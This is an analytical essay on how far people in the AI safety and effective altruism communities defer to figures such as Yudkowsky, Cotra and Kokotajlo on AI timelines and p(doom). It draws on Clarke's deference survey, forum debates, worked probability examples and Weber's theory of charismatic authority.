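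In *Deference on AI timelines*, Clarke (2023) reported whom people said they deferred to most, second-most and third-most. Respondents could name themselves if they relied on their own independent impression. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other answer. Cotra then worked at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, and had written "Bio Anchors", a report that forecasts advanced AI by comparing the computing power it might need with that of biological systems such as the brain.

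Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Holden Karnofsky and Yudkowsky came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below them. Bostrom was in neither leading group. When Clarke instead gave three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, the order changed slightly but the same people stayed at the top.

On timelines, then, later analysts had more followers than the founders. But this doesn't show that Yudkowsky had equally modest influence over people's p(doom), which was Garfinkel's concern. Yudkowsky avoids naming years, which gives people little to adopt on timelines, yet he still ranked beside Christiano and Kokotajlo.

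The survey has other limits. Its respondents were self-selected and found it through a post urging people to admit their deference. They ranked their sources without saying how much weight they gave each one, so someone who relies 90% on her own judgement and 10% on Cotra's would give the same first two answers as someone who relies 51% on her own and 49% on Cotra's.

The line between deferring and thinking for oneself is also vague. One of Clarke's examples is a person who spends half an hour putting their own numbers into Cotra's model without knowing whether they accept all its assumptions. Asked whom they defer to, that person could honestly answer either "myself" or "Cotra".

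Commenters suspected the count for "myself" was too high, because people in this community admire independent views. One thought anonymity might not remove the bias, since people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view of their own. Another reader said that even when she thought she had her own timeline, it was largely shaped by hearing that Cotra said 2040 or 2050 and Kokotajlo said five to seven years. She said she would have given their forecasts less weight if she were meeting them for the first time.

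No later survey appears to have repeated the question, so the 2022 answers are a poor guide to whom people defer to now, especially because Kokotajlo became much better known with AI 2027.

### The reaction to "Death with Dignity"

Garfinkel's own evidence was the response to Yudkowsky's April essay. He could not imagine a similar post by anyone else having nearly as large an effect, and concluded that Yudkowsky's beliefs influence people beyond the reasons he gives for them. Yudkowsky published his conclusion in April and most of the supporting argument in June, so the April reaction looks like a reaction to Yudkowsky himself.

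One commenter denied that the two were really separate. In late 2021, MIRI had published discussions in which Yudkowsky explained, over hundreds of thousands of words, why he thought alignment was hard, and readers may have had those arguments in mind. The commenter also thought the essay was mainly valuable for its advice about rationalisation, convenient assumptions and ethical limits, which people could respond to without changing their p(doom). A second commenter agreed that many readers had missed this, and was surprised that the essay had changed anyone's idea of what Yudkowsky believed, since he was normally so gloomy.

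These replies may support Garfinkel's argument more than they weaken it. Anyone who had followed the 2021 discussions already knew Yudkowsky's arguments and conclusion and had little to learn in April, so the people whose estimates moved are more likely to be those who hadn't followed the discussions. A third commenter doubted that many people who shared Yudkowsky's views had read the discussions, because they were very long, badly organised and had no summaries.

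The third commenter also suggested a middle position, in which people may read the arguments on both sides and then trust Yudkowsky's weighing of them because of his status, his confidence, his emotive style or his references to complicated models that he often doesn't explain. Suppose a reader understands the main arguments and replies and would say 30% if she decided alone, but says 80% because Yudkowsky knows the same arguments and is still sure. She can give reasons for her belief and may sincerely deny that she is deferring, but 50 of her 80 percentage points come from trust in him. This is the most plausible account of how a list such as *AGI Ruin* persuades people, since Yudkowsky never shows how its points combine.

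It is also unclear how much anyone's estimate changed. Nobody asked readers for their p(doom) before and after the April essay, so the evidence is mostly that people were upset and talked about it a lot. Someone who had put the risk at 50% for years might find an essay about dying with dignity distressing and still say 50%. Some of those who did change their estimates may have had good reason to, because they had learned that the founder of an institute with years of experience in alignment saw almost no hope of solving it. Outsiders can reasonably learn from such testimony about how the research was going.

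A newcomer to effective altruism commented on Garfinkel's essay that he had been puzzled to see so little resistance to confident predictions of doom within ten years, and had attributed it to "reverence and fealty" towards Yudkowsky. But a commenter on the LessWrong link-post of the essay pointed out that people in the field who disagree with Yudkowsky may not bother to engage with him or the communities around him. If they stay away, a newcomer will see widespread agreement even if everyone who remains reached their view independently.

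A better test would give the April essay to two groups of people who had never heard of Yudkowsky. One group would read it with a short account of his standing in the field, and the other would read it under an unknown name. If the first group's estimates rose much more, the gap would measure deference.

### Do other groups defer less?

In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) called effective altruism's deference culture "pretty strong". He linked this to organisations such as GiveWell, through which many people discover the movement. GiveWell exists because evaluating charities is hard, and most donors do better to rely on people who study them full time. But Savoie often met deeply involved members who had not investigated even major questions for themselves, such as which cause to work on or which career to choose.

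Savoie thought the right amount of deference depends on how much a person knows and how much time they have. He imagines John, who has read one book on effective altruism and gives 10% of his income to charities that GiveWell recommends. Savoie thinks John is right to defer. He also imagines Sally, who has led a student group, works full time in the movement, and knows of good opportunities that most people have missed. She spends several dozen hours looking into a few of them, then gives her money to professional grantmakers because she assumes they know better. Savoie considers this a real loss. He thinks people should defer less as they learn more, but Clarke's results can't show whether they do, because he did not report them by experience.

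Kokotajlo asked which cultures Savoie was comparing effective altruism with. He had spent time among graduate students, law students and volunteers, and suspected that effective altruists were much more likely to say they were deferring. People in other groups would say "I think X" and might not know why they thought it. Suppose that 60% of the opinions in each of two groups are borrowed, and that one group admits to half its borrowing and the other to a tenth. An observer who counts only admitted borrowing will find 30% in the first group and 6% in the second, and wrongly conclude that the first defers five times as much.

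Kokotajlo's objection weakens Savoie's evidence, but it doesn't show that academics or other movements defer more, and he didn't claim that it did. Another commenter, Judith, replied that effective altruists defer a lot compared with the standards they set themselves, however much other people defer. Kokotajlo agreed, and said that too much deference on AI timelines had particularly frustrated him.

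Another commenter argued that effective altruists should defer less than other groups because they ask questions, such as those about moral philosophy or the distant future, on which an expert may not be much more reliable than a clever student. People thinking independently about such questions should reach widely different answers, so the commenter found it suspicious that so many effective altruists had arrived at longtermism, the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. The suspicion is fair, but the agreement may also arise because people who already lean towards longtermism are more likely to join.

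The same commenter wondered whether MIRI researchers got most of their ideas from one another, but admitted to knowing very little about MIRI. Kokotajlo replied that in his experience people from MIRI deferred less than almost anyone in effective altruism, and that if anybody deferred too little, they did. He may be right, but it would be hard to tell from their conclusions, because an institute tends to attract people who already agree with its founder.

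Stefan Schubert, a researcher in the community, thought effective altruists deferred too little. He argued that people generally trust their own beliefs too much and that effective altruists had probably not corrected for this enough. When someone asked for specific examples, he gave none, explaining that people will agree on whether someone deferred too little only if they agree on who was right.

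Savoie replied with cases in which people had done well to ignore experienced advisers. He named Charity Entrepreneurship, which he had co-founded, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was giving large sums to the movement. FTX collapsed five months later, and a jury eventually convicted its founder of fraud, so that example now supports the advisers.

Savoie had a better argument against trusting people just because they have spent longer on a question. Research institutes may hire people who already hold certain views, and outsiders often assume that someone has examined an issue far more carefully than anyone has.

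### How three opinions become twenty

Borrowed opinions can create an apparent consensus. In an invented example, a newcomer asks twenty people for their p(doom). Only three have studied the question independently, and Ana says 80%, Boris says 30% and Carla says 10%. The other seventeen repeat a figure they have heard, twelve of them Ana's, three Boris's and two Carla's. The newcomer hears 80% thirteen times, 30% four times and 10% three times.

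| | Treating all twenty as independent | Counting each source once |
|---|---|---|
| Average estimate | 59.5% | 40% |
| People who think doom is likelier than not | 13 of 20 | 1 of 3 |
| Typical error of the average | 7 percentage points | 17 percentage points |

The last row assumes that each independent estimate is typically wrong by 30 points. Averaging *n* of them reduces the error to 30/√*n*, which is about 7 points for twenty people and 17 for three. But the newcomer doesn't have twenty independent estimates. Because Ana's opinion makes up 13/20 of her average, Boris's 4/20 and Carla's 3/20, its typical error is

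30 × √(13² + 4² + 3²) / 20 ≈ 21 points

She thinks her average is accurate to within about 7 points, but it is less reliable than if she had spoken only to Ana, Boris and Carla. The problem is harder to spot in real life because people round or slightly adjust the figures they borrow. If four of Ana's followers say 75% and another four say 85%, their answers look more like separate judgements, although they contain no new information.

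Ana's popularity might be some evidence for her view if her followers had compared all three arguments and would have stopped following her if hers were bad, but it is no evidence if they chose her because she was already popular. A cascade that starts with Carla would cause the opposite error and make the danger look too small.

The survey has a mild version of this problem. Clarke put Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the Bio Anchors report in one cluster because he thought their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A respondent who named all three people may feel she has consulted widely, but one wrong assumption could mislead all three. A commenter also suspected that some of the less popular names deferred to people in the leading clusters. If so, the results understate how much the community depends on a few sources.

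### What the proposed norms would cost

Clarke proposed that people say where their timelines come from. Someone might say, for instance, that they defer to Cotra because she seems to have thought about it the most, or that they have no view and don't know whom to trust. If the seventeen followers in the example named their sources, the newcomer could remove the repeats and get back to an average of 40%. Clarke acknowledged that borrowed timelines are not always bad, because the field needs people working seriously from several assumptions about when AI will arrive.

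Naming a source takes only a few seconds, but it can be embarrassing among people who prize independent thought. It also requires people to know where their beliefs came from, and the reader influenced by Cotra and Kokotajlo had to practise tracing theirs. A follower who got Ana's figure from a friend may name the friend, and the newcomer will then count the friend as a fourth source. If everyone says they defer to Cotra, newcomers will learn that Cotra is the person to defer to, so the norm could strengthen the habit of deferring. One of Savoie's commenters added that being open about deference makes a community look more reliable than it is.

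A second norm asks people to give their independent impression separately from their all-things-considered view. Emrik, another commenter on Savoie's post, gave an example of why this helps. Two equally rational people start with odds of 1:6 on a claim, or about 14%. One finds evidence that takes her to 2:1, or 67%. The other finds different evidence and reaches 1:2, or 33%. His evidence tripled the odds, so she should triple hers too, to 6:1, or 86%. If she hears only his final figure, she may instead average the two and drop to 50%. If he had copied the 33% from someone whose evidence she had already taken into account, she should stay at 67%. She can't tell from his figure alone whether to raise her estimate, lower it or leave it unchanged.

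Emrik doubted that people can keep the two kinds of opinion separate for long. Anyone who tries must keep two estimates of everything, and the supposedly independent one will gradually drift toward what their friends think. People who publish an unadjusted estimate also risk seeming reckless. Ngo thought this had happened to Yudkowsky.

A third norm is to form a view before asking other people for theirs. Savoie recommends a version of this for experienced members, who should read the original arguments and their best critics. He points out that asking the leader of a local group would also be deferring. This norm takes the most work. If each of Clarke's 91 respondents spent forty hours studying timelines, the total would be about two years of full-time work, and many of the resulting forecasts would probably be worse than Cotra's. The norm is also hard to follow because most newcomers hear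 a famous person's forecast before they know enough to make their own.

Emrik proposed instead that people follow different norms depending on their role. A funder needs accurate beliefs and should freely adopt other people's, but others should be wary of copying hers. A researcher looking for new ideas should avoid ending up with the same beliefs as everyone else, even if that means being wrong more often. A forecaster whom many people rely on has to consider the effects of their repeating his number, and will often do best to report his own impression. This is more realistic than asking everyone to follow all three norms. It puts the heaviest duty of disclosure on people such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Cotra, whose estimates are repeated most widely.

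Some prominent people seem to have adopted the first two norms. When Cotra compared AI with biosecurity in 2025, she said her figures for biological risk came largely from a colleague. About nine months after AI 2027, Kokotajlo and his colleagues published an updated forecast and labelled it his all-things-considered view. Cotra and Kokotajlo already had a professional interest in forecasting, and nobody has measured whether ordinary members of the field follow these norms. In November 2025, three years after Clarke's post, Benson-Tilsen was still asking people to name the sources of their opinions.

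## Charisma or argument: two readings of the debates

Members of the AI safety community have argued for years, mostly in public, about how far to trust one man. An admirer can take this as a sign that nobody in the community is above criticism, while a sceptic can ask why a field with so many capable researchers still needs the argument.

### The two readings at their strongest

On the argument reading, Yudkowsky has influence because he made a case that other people examined and partly accepted, and they dispute him more openly than disciples usually dispute a prophet. LessWrong and the EA Forum, the sites where his ideas spread, also host lists of his failed forecasts. Christiano published a long list of disagreements with him, and more people in Clarke's survey deferred to Cotra on AI timelines than to either man. Even Ngo, his fullest defender, thought Yudkowsky's worldview was probably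 wrong.

On the charisma reading, the community would not keep debating Yudkowsky himself if it could rely on the arguments. Chemists don't debate how much weight to give the founders of chemistry, because they can repeat the experiments. In AI safety, an essay that contained little argument upset many readers, apparently because of who had written it. Critics then collected Yudkowsky's errors to counter his influence, and admirers such as Benson-Tilsen wrote advice on how to defer safely. Both groups evidently believe that he has a lot of authority, since they took such trouble to limit it.

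The debates alone aren't enough to decide between these readings. Members of a political party may criticise their leader in public and still follow him. People without decisive experiments must discuss one another's credibility, whether or not any of them is charismatic. Max Weber's account of charismatic authority suggests more specific things to look for. Garfinkel, Ngo and their readers argued about track records and probabilities, so applying Weber's account to them is an interpretation from outside the debate.

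### What a charismatic following looks like

Weber thought that followers recognise a charismatic leader freely, because of some proof of his gifts, originally always a miracle. The leader, however, believes that people have a duty to recognise him. But he must keep proving himself, above all by benefiting his followers. In China, a drought or a flood could force the emperor to do public penance or even abdicate, because people took it as a sign that he lacked the virtue his position required.

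*Charisma disenchanted* (2013) argues that charismatic authority is a social status that depends more on followers' recognition than on the leader's own magnetism. If so, Yudkowsky's attitude to his influence tells us little about whether his authority is charismatic. In 2007 he warned that every cause tends to turn into a cult unless its members resist, but a leader can give such a warning sincerely and still have followers who admire him more for it.

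Weber also described how such groups choose their inner circle. He wrote that charisma can be "awakened" and "tested" but not learned or taught. Yudkowsky's test for a core researcher, whether the person could have written *AGI Ruin* unprompted, is uncomfortably close to this. But the test also has an ordinary explanation, because in any new subject people who can find problems for themselves are more useful than people who need to be told about them. The test has also plainly not controlled who enters the field, which has plenty of researchers even though, by Yudkowsky's own account, apparently nobody else had passed it.

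A charismatic following faces its crisis when the leader disappears. His authority was personal, and his followers want to keep their community, their status and, increasingly, their incomes. Weber listed six ways of finding a successor:

- The group searches for someone with particular marks, as Tibetan Buddhists do for a new Dalai Lama.
- It leaves the choice to an oracle or the drawing of lots.
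- The old leader names his successor.
- The leader's closest followers identify the right person, and the community recognises him.
- The group treats charisma as hereditary.
- A ritual such as anointing passes charisma on, until it belongs to an office and no longer depends on the qualities of the person who holds it.

In each case, people gradually stop relying on one person's gifts and start relying on a custom or procedure.

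Yudkowsky is alive and still writing, so AI safety has not faced this crisis. But the field already has some features of the later stage. Soares ran MIRI in 2022 while Yudkowsky remained its best-known thinker, and many researchers and grantmakers are paid to work on the cause. Weber expected this of any movement that lasts, because a few devoted enthusiasts will live on gifts, but most followers eventually need to earn a living from their calling.

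### Consent, reason and shared values

Weber described a change in charismatic groups that makes the argument reading harder to establish. As a group's organisation becomes more rational, its members may stop thinking they owe the leader recognition. They come to believe that their recognition gives him authority and that they are free to withdraw it. In Weber's phrase, he becomes leader "by the grace of those who follow him". This resembles Benson-Tilsen's idea of the trusted thinker as a steward whom people can dismiss at any time.

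Weber doubted that such consent always puts followers in charge. His main example was the plebiscite, a popular vote that confirms a leader in power. Both Napoleons held such votes after seizing power by force. Weber called this a type of charismatic authority in which "the authoritarian element is concealed". The leader claims only to carry out the people's will, but their personal devotion to him lets him direct it. Similarly, a community might allow anyone to reject its founder and still follow him in practice. The freedom to reject him is more convincing when people have used it, as Christiano and the many respondents who preferred Cotra's timelines did.

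Rationalists might answer that they are devoted to reason and not to any person. But Weber wrote, once and briefly, of a charismatic glorification of reason. He considered it the last form that charisma had taken, and thought Robespierre had given it its characteristic expression. Breuer (2014) traced this idea in *Le charisme de la raison*. In his reconstruction, people first attributed charisma to magic, then to prophets with a persuasive message, and finally to reason, detached from any particular person. From 1793, French revolutionaries closed churches and reopened them as temples of reason, where young women presided as goddesses. Robespierre attacked these scattered cults, and the Convention replaced them with the worship of a single Supreme Being.

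Breuer argued that nothing like this happened in the American Revolution. James Madison praised the public's reason but considered it fallible, and John Dickinson told the Philadelphia Convention to be guided by experience because reason might mislead them. Both attitudes exist in AI safety. People who place bets and score old forecasts use experience to check their reasoning, as Dickinson advised. Someone who accepts near-certain doom because of an impressive chain of reasoning has much more faith in reason alone. Yudkowsky has encouraged both habits. He taught his readers to look for their own biases, but he reached his most confident conclusions largely from first principles. In a community that reveres good reasoning, the person who seems to reason best may gain charisma as a result, even though every member would say that only the argument counts.

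Shared values could also explain why people follow a founder. Weber distinguished four types of action but only three types of authority. Willer (1967), in *Max Weber's Missing Authority Type*, derived a fourth from action that people take because they believe it is valuable in itself. He called it "ideological" authority, which rests on faith in a systematic set of norms. In 1975, the sociologist Roberta Satow also proposed authority based on shared values as the missing type. According to Canopy Forum's *Playing with Fire Again* (2024), Weber mentioned such authority occasionally but inconsistently, and implied that it has something in common with charisma, because in both cases people find the meaning of an action in performing it, whatever its result.

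Yudkowsky's April essay has some of this spirit, since he asked people to behave well even though he expected them to lose. But he defined dignity by its effect on the odds of survival, so he was still asking for results. If shared values hold the community together, its members will follow him only while they think he serves those values, and they could replace him without much of a crisis.

### What each reading leads one to expect

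| | If authority rests on argument | If the community is managing charisma |
|---|---|---|
| Failed forecasts | Readers trust him less on the kind of claim that failed | Readers excuse the failures, until he loses his following altogether |
| Critics | Their reception depends on the quality of their case | Devoted readers punish them even when their case is good |
| Allies and successors | Readers ask how they reached their views | Readers count their loyalty as confirmation |
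| The leader's replies | He answers the best objections in detail | He treats disagreement as a failure to recognise his gifts |

Most of the evidence comes from forum threads, whose participants are unlikely to represent everyone in the field.

### Failed forecasts

Yudkowsky's wrong forecasts from 1999 and 2001 did him little visible harm. He had far more influence in 2022 than in 2001, although nobody had built the AI he expected. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, Garfinkel said he chose predictions he thought were underappreciated. Some had been public for two decades, so people who praised Yudkowsky's record had either overlooked or disregarded them. That counts against the argument reading. But readers also had good reason to trust him more over those years, because AI had advanced quickly and many experts had come to share his worry.

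Once somebody had collected the errors, readers mostly behaved in line with the argument reading. Several of Garfinkel's critics agreed that Yudkowsky was overconfident but still valued his ideas. Oliver Habryka became less confident in Yudkowsky's picture of small teams when he saw how many people had worked on GPT-4. In each case, people reduced their trust in Yudkowsky only where the evidence was bad. This would be harder for followers who believed in a leader's special gifts, because one clear failure would put the gifts themselves in doubt.

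Weber's charismatic leaders lose authority when they fail to help their followers, but Yudkowsky can cite his own institute's failure as confirmation that alignment is nearly impossible. This inference is partly sound. Suppose a small institute would fail 95% of the time if alignment is nearly impossible, and 80% of the time if it is merely hard. Its failure then favours the gloomier view by a factor of about 1.2, which would raise a reader's confidence in that view from 50% to 54%. A group with different ideas might also have done better. The reader can reasonably move further if the researchers explain what went wrong and why other approaches would meet the same obstacle, but if she moves much further without that explanation, she is treating Yudkowsky's failure as proof of his insight.

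### What critics pay

Garfinkel's post was popular with readers, although one commenter wondered whether it broke the forum's rules. The attack by Bentham's Bulldog was less popular with Yudkowsky's core audience on LessWrong. In a copy from 2024, it has a net score of −32 there and +47 on the EA Forum.

Both groups of readers saw the same charges, so the 79-point gap probably reflects differences between the readers. On the charisma reading, Yudkowsky's most devoted followers voted the post down because it attacked him. But LessWrong's regulars had also spent more time on philosophical zombies and decision theory, and could have voted it down for its weaker charges or its insulting title. Both sites give extra weight to the votes of established users, so a fairly small group can change a score a lot. A better test would be to post two equally good and equally rude critiques on LessWrong,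 one of Yudkowsky and one of a thinker with no following there.

About ten effective altruists published a long critique of their movement in January 2023, and it drew a distinction that may explain both receptions. They thought the movement welcomed "shallow" criticism, meaning small technical corrections in its own language, but resisted "deep" criticism, which might question its basic methods, target prominent figures or sound like the work of an outsider. Garfinkel did target a prominent figure, but he used the community's vocabulary, admitted that his examples were cherry-picked and made a modest claim. His experience shows that a careful insider can criticise Yudkowsky safely, but that isn't enough to support the argument reading.

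The group stayed anonymous because its members feared for their careers and funding. They gave the example of a pseudonymous entry in a contest for criticism of the movement. The entry warned about taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, and did not win a prize. Someone also posted a comment with reasons to distrust Bankman-Fried, but deleted it after other users heavily downvoted it.

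If these fears were justified, critics risked losing funding, but charisma need not have been the cause. A funder can turn down a critic without revering anyone. Weber distinguished believing that a leader has a right to lead from feigning loyalty out of opportunism or material self-interest. A researcher who keeps quiet to protect a grant is responding to the funder's power over her income.

### Admiration for intelligence

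Carla Zoe Cremer had described something closer to charisma in 2020, drawing on her previous five years' experience of effective altruism. She thought the movement prized intelligence so highly that its admired figures attracted a fan base. Members showed humility by saying how much less intelligent they thought they were than the leaders, although she believed there was no record of the leaders' IQs. She thought this also discouraged criticism. If a leader's decision puzzled a member, either the decision was bad or the member had misunderstood it, and a member who spoke up risked looking slow. Others had told Cremer that they shared her worries but kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding.

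People who treat their leaders as exceptionally gifted fit Weber's definition of charisma fairly well. But Cremer named a dozen admired people, including Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Christiano and Hanson. Weber thought that when two charismatic leaders make rival claims, only one can be in the right and the other must be guilty of a wrong. Yudkowsky has had long public disputes with Christiano and Hanson, and the community kept admiring all three. This suggests that the community has too much respect for clever people in general, more than that it is devoted to one founder.

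Both critiques also describe pressure to accept a package of beliefs. The anonymous group complained that organisations looking for "value-aligned" people often meant those who accepted an orthodoxy that included utilitarianism, longtermism and a particular approach to existential risk. Cremer compared surveys of moral views. In 2019, 81% of effective altruists favoured consequentialism, the view that only the results of actions matter morally, while a survey of philosophers had found 23%. Willer's ideological authority would produce roughly this gap, but the surveys don't show that anyone conformed, because people who already care most about results are more likely to join a movement devoted to doing the most good.

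Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, who studied AI safety's epistemic culture in 2024, also attributed its strength to institutions. They described how online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions support one another. Such a system could keep spreading an early leader's ideas after people had stopped revering him. In 2025 the writer Ozy Brennan examined several small cult-like groups that formed among rationalists. Those groups had their own leaders, so they are weak evidence of devotion to Yudkowsky, but they show that an interest in rationality doesn't protect people from gurus.

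### Whether Soares is independent evidence

The charisma reading would gain support if readers treated agreement from Yudkowsky's colleagues as automatic confirmation. The best example to check is the exchange about Nate Soares under Garfinkel's post. The commenter who brought up Soares stressed that Soares had entered the field much later than Yudkowsky, and ranked him among the ten most talented alignment researchers with years of experience and a detailed view of their own. The commenter argued that since people often mentioned that Christiano had talked with Yudkowsky at length and still disagreed, they should in fairness also mention that Soares agreed.

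One objection was that MIRI was unlikely to have a director who disagreed with Yudkowsky. The commenter replied that Soares's ability and research mattered, and that his job was mostly irrelevant.

Suppose MIRI can choose its director from twenty capable researchers, of whom ten agree with Yudkowsky if he is right and four if he is wrong. If a researcher picked at random agrees with him, the odds that Yudkowsky is right rise by a factor of 2.5. But if MIRI considers only people who agree, it will find a suitable director in either case, so the director's agreement is no evidence that Yudkowsky is right. The number of the twenty who agree would be good evidence, but nobody has counted. Soares's agreement would be stronger evidence if he had reached his view before MIRI had any reason to select him for it, or if he had seriously tried to refute it.

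When another commenter pointed out that Garfinkel's rule already counted both men, the first commenter replied that Garfinkel had stated it only for Yudkowsky. The participants never settled how much weight Soares's opinion should add. But they asked where his opinion came from and whether he could have disagreed, and his supporter wanted people to examine his track record as well. Nobody suggested trusting Soares because of his office or his closeness to the founder, which also suggests that they wanted independent evidence.

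### "This is kinda long"

In 2023, the alignment researcher Quintin Pope published a detailed critique of what Yudkowsky had said on a podcast. Yudkowsky replied, "This is kinda long", and asked which point was strongest, in case he had time for only one. He also found it surprising that anyone would respond to unrehearsed remarks for a lay audience, and suggested picking an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope had already answered its item about human evolution seven months earlier. That post had drawn less than 5% as many comments in those seven months as the new critique drew in a day.

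Pope offered two parts of the critique. He thought his strongest point was about whether current AI systems improve themselves, but he most wanted a response on evolution. Yudkowsky answered the point about self-improvement, saying that Pope had misunderstood him and that he had meant only that GPT-4 does not get smarter each time somebody runs it. Pope added the correction to his post and explained why he still thought Yudkowsky was wrong.

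Many readers disliked the first reply. One said it enraged him, because Pope had done the work that people in the field accuse their critics of avoiding. Another, who had donated to MIRI, said the reply had slightly lowered his probability of doom. Others answered that Yudkowsky had debated Christiano, Ngo and Shah at length and could not be expected to respond to everyone. One of them thought asking for a single point was better than ignoring the post.

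The donor's reaction is partly reasonable, because an expert who won't answer objections may not have good answers. But a brusque comment has almost no bearing on whether alignment is hard. If the comment changed the donor's estimate, part of that estimate must have come from trust in Yudkowsky.

Readers had made a related complaint in an older LessWrong discussion. One, who was trying to write about the debate with Hanson, found Yudkowsky's points so unclear that very little remained even after he had filled the gaps with his best guesses. Another thought that an institute that attracts only poor critics should first suspect that it has explained itself badly.

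Yudkowsky's conduct doesn't fit either reading neatly. A leader who considered recognition a duty would be unlikely to ask a critic for his best point, or to write "Why privately?!" to someone who had kept his disagreements to himself. But if Yudkowsky wanted his authority to rest on argument alone, he had good reason to answer Pope about evolution, which is Yudkowsky's main evidence for one of his central claims. Fame explains some of this, since thousands of people have opinions about his work and he has time for only a few of them. Garfinkel reported in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates* that Yudkowsky had not had time to check that post for errors either, and called this understandable. But fame also protects Yudkowsky, because he can ignore a good objection and keep his readers, while an unknown researcher who did the same might lose the few he had.

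### Why charisma would not make the claims false

Yudkowsky could have a charismatic following in Weber's full sense and still be right about AI. Weber put the greatest prophets and heroes in the same class as Joseph Smith, the founder of Mormonism, who he thought might have been a sophisticated swindler. People become devoted both to leaders who are right and to leaders who are wrong, and unless one kind attracts devotion more readily than the other, that devotion is no evidence about the leader's claims.

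If people adopted Yudkowsky's view because of his charisma, their agreement is weaker evidence that he is right. Suppose a reader gives catastrophe a 30% chance, after letting the agreement of a hundred thoughtful people who share Yudkowsky's alarm triple her odds. If she then learns that all of them simply adopted his view, she should undo the tripling, which takes her odds from 3:7 to 1:7, or a probability of 12.5%. She has no reason to go lower, because that was her estimate before she counted the followers, and the arguments she checked herself are as good as they were. A critic who drops from 30% to 1% because the community reminds him of a cult makes much the same mistake as a follower who jumps to 95% because the founder seems brilliant.
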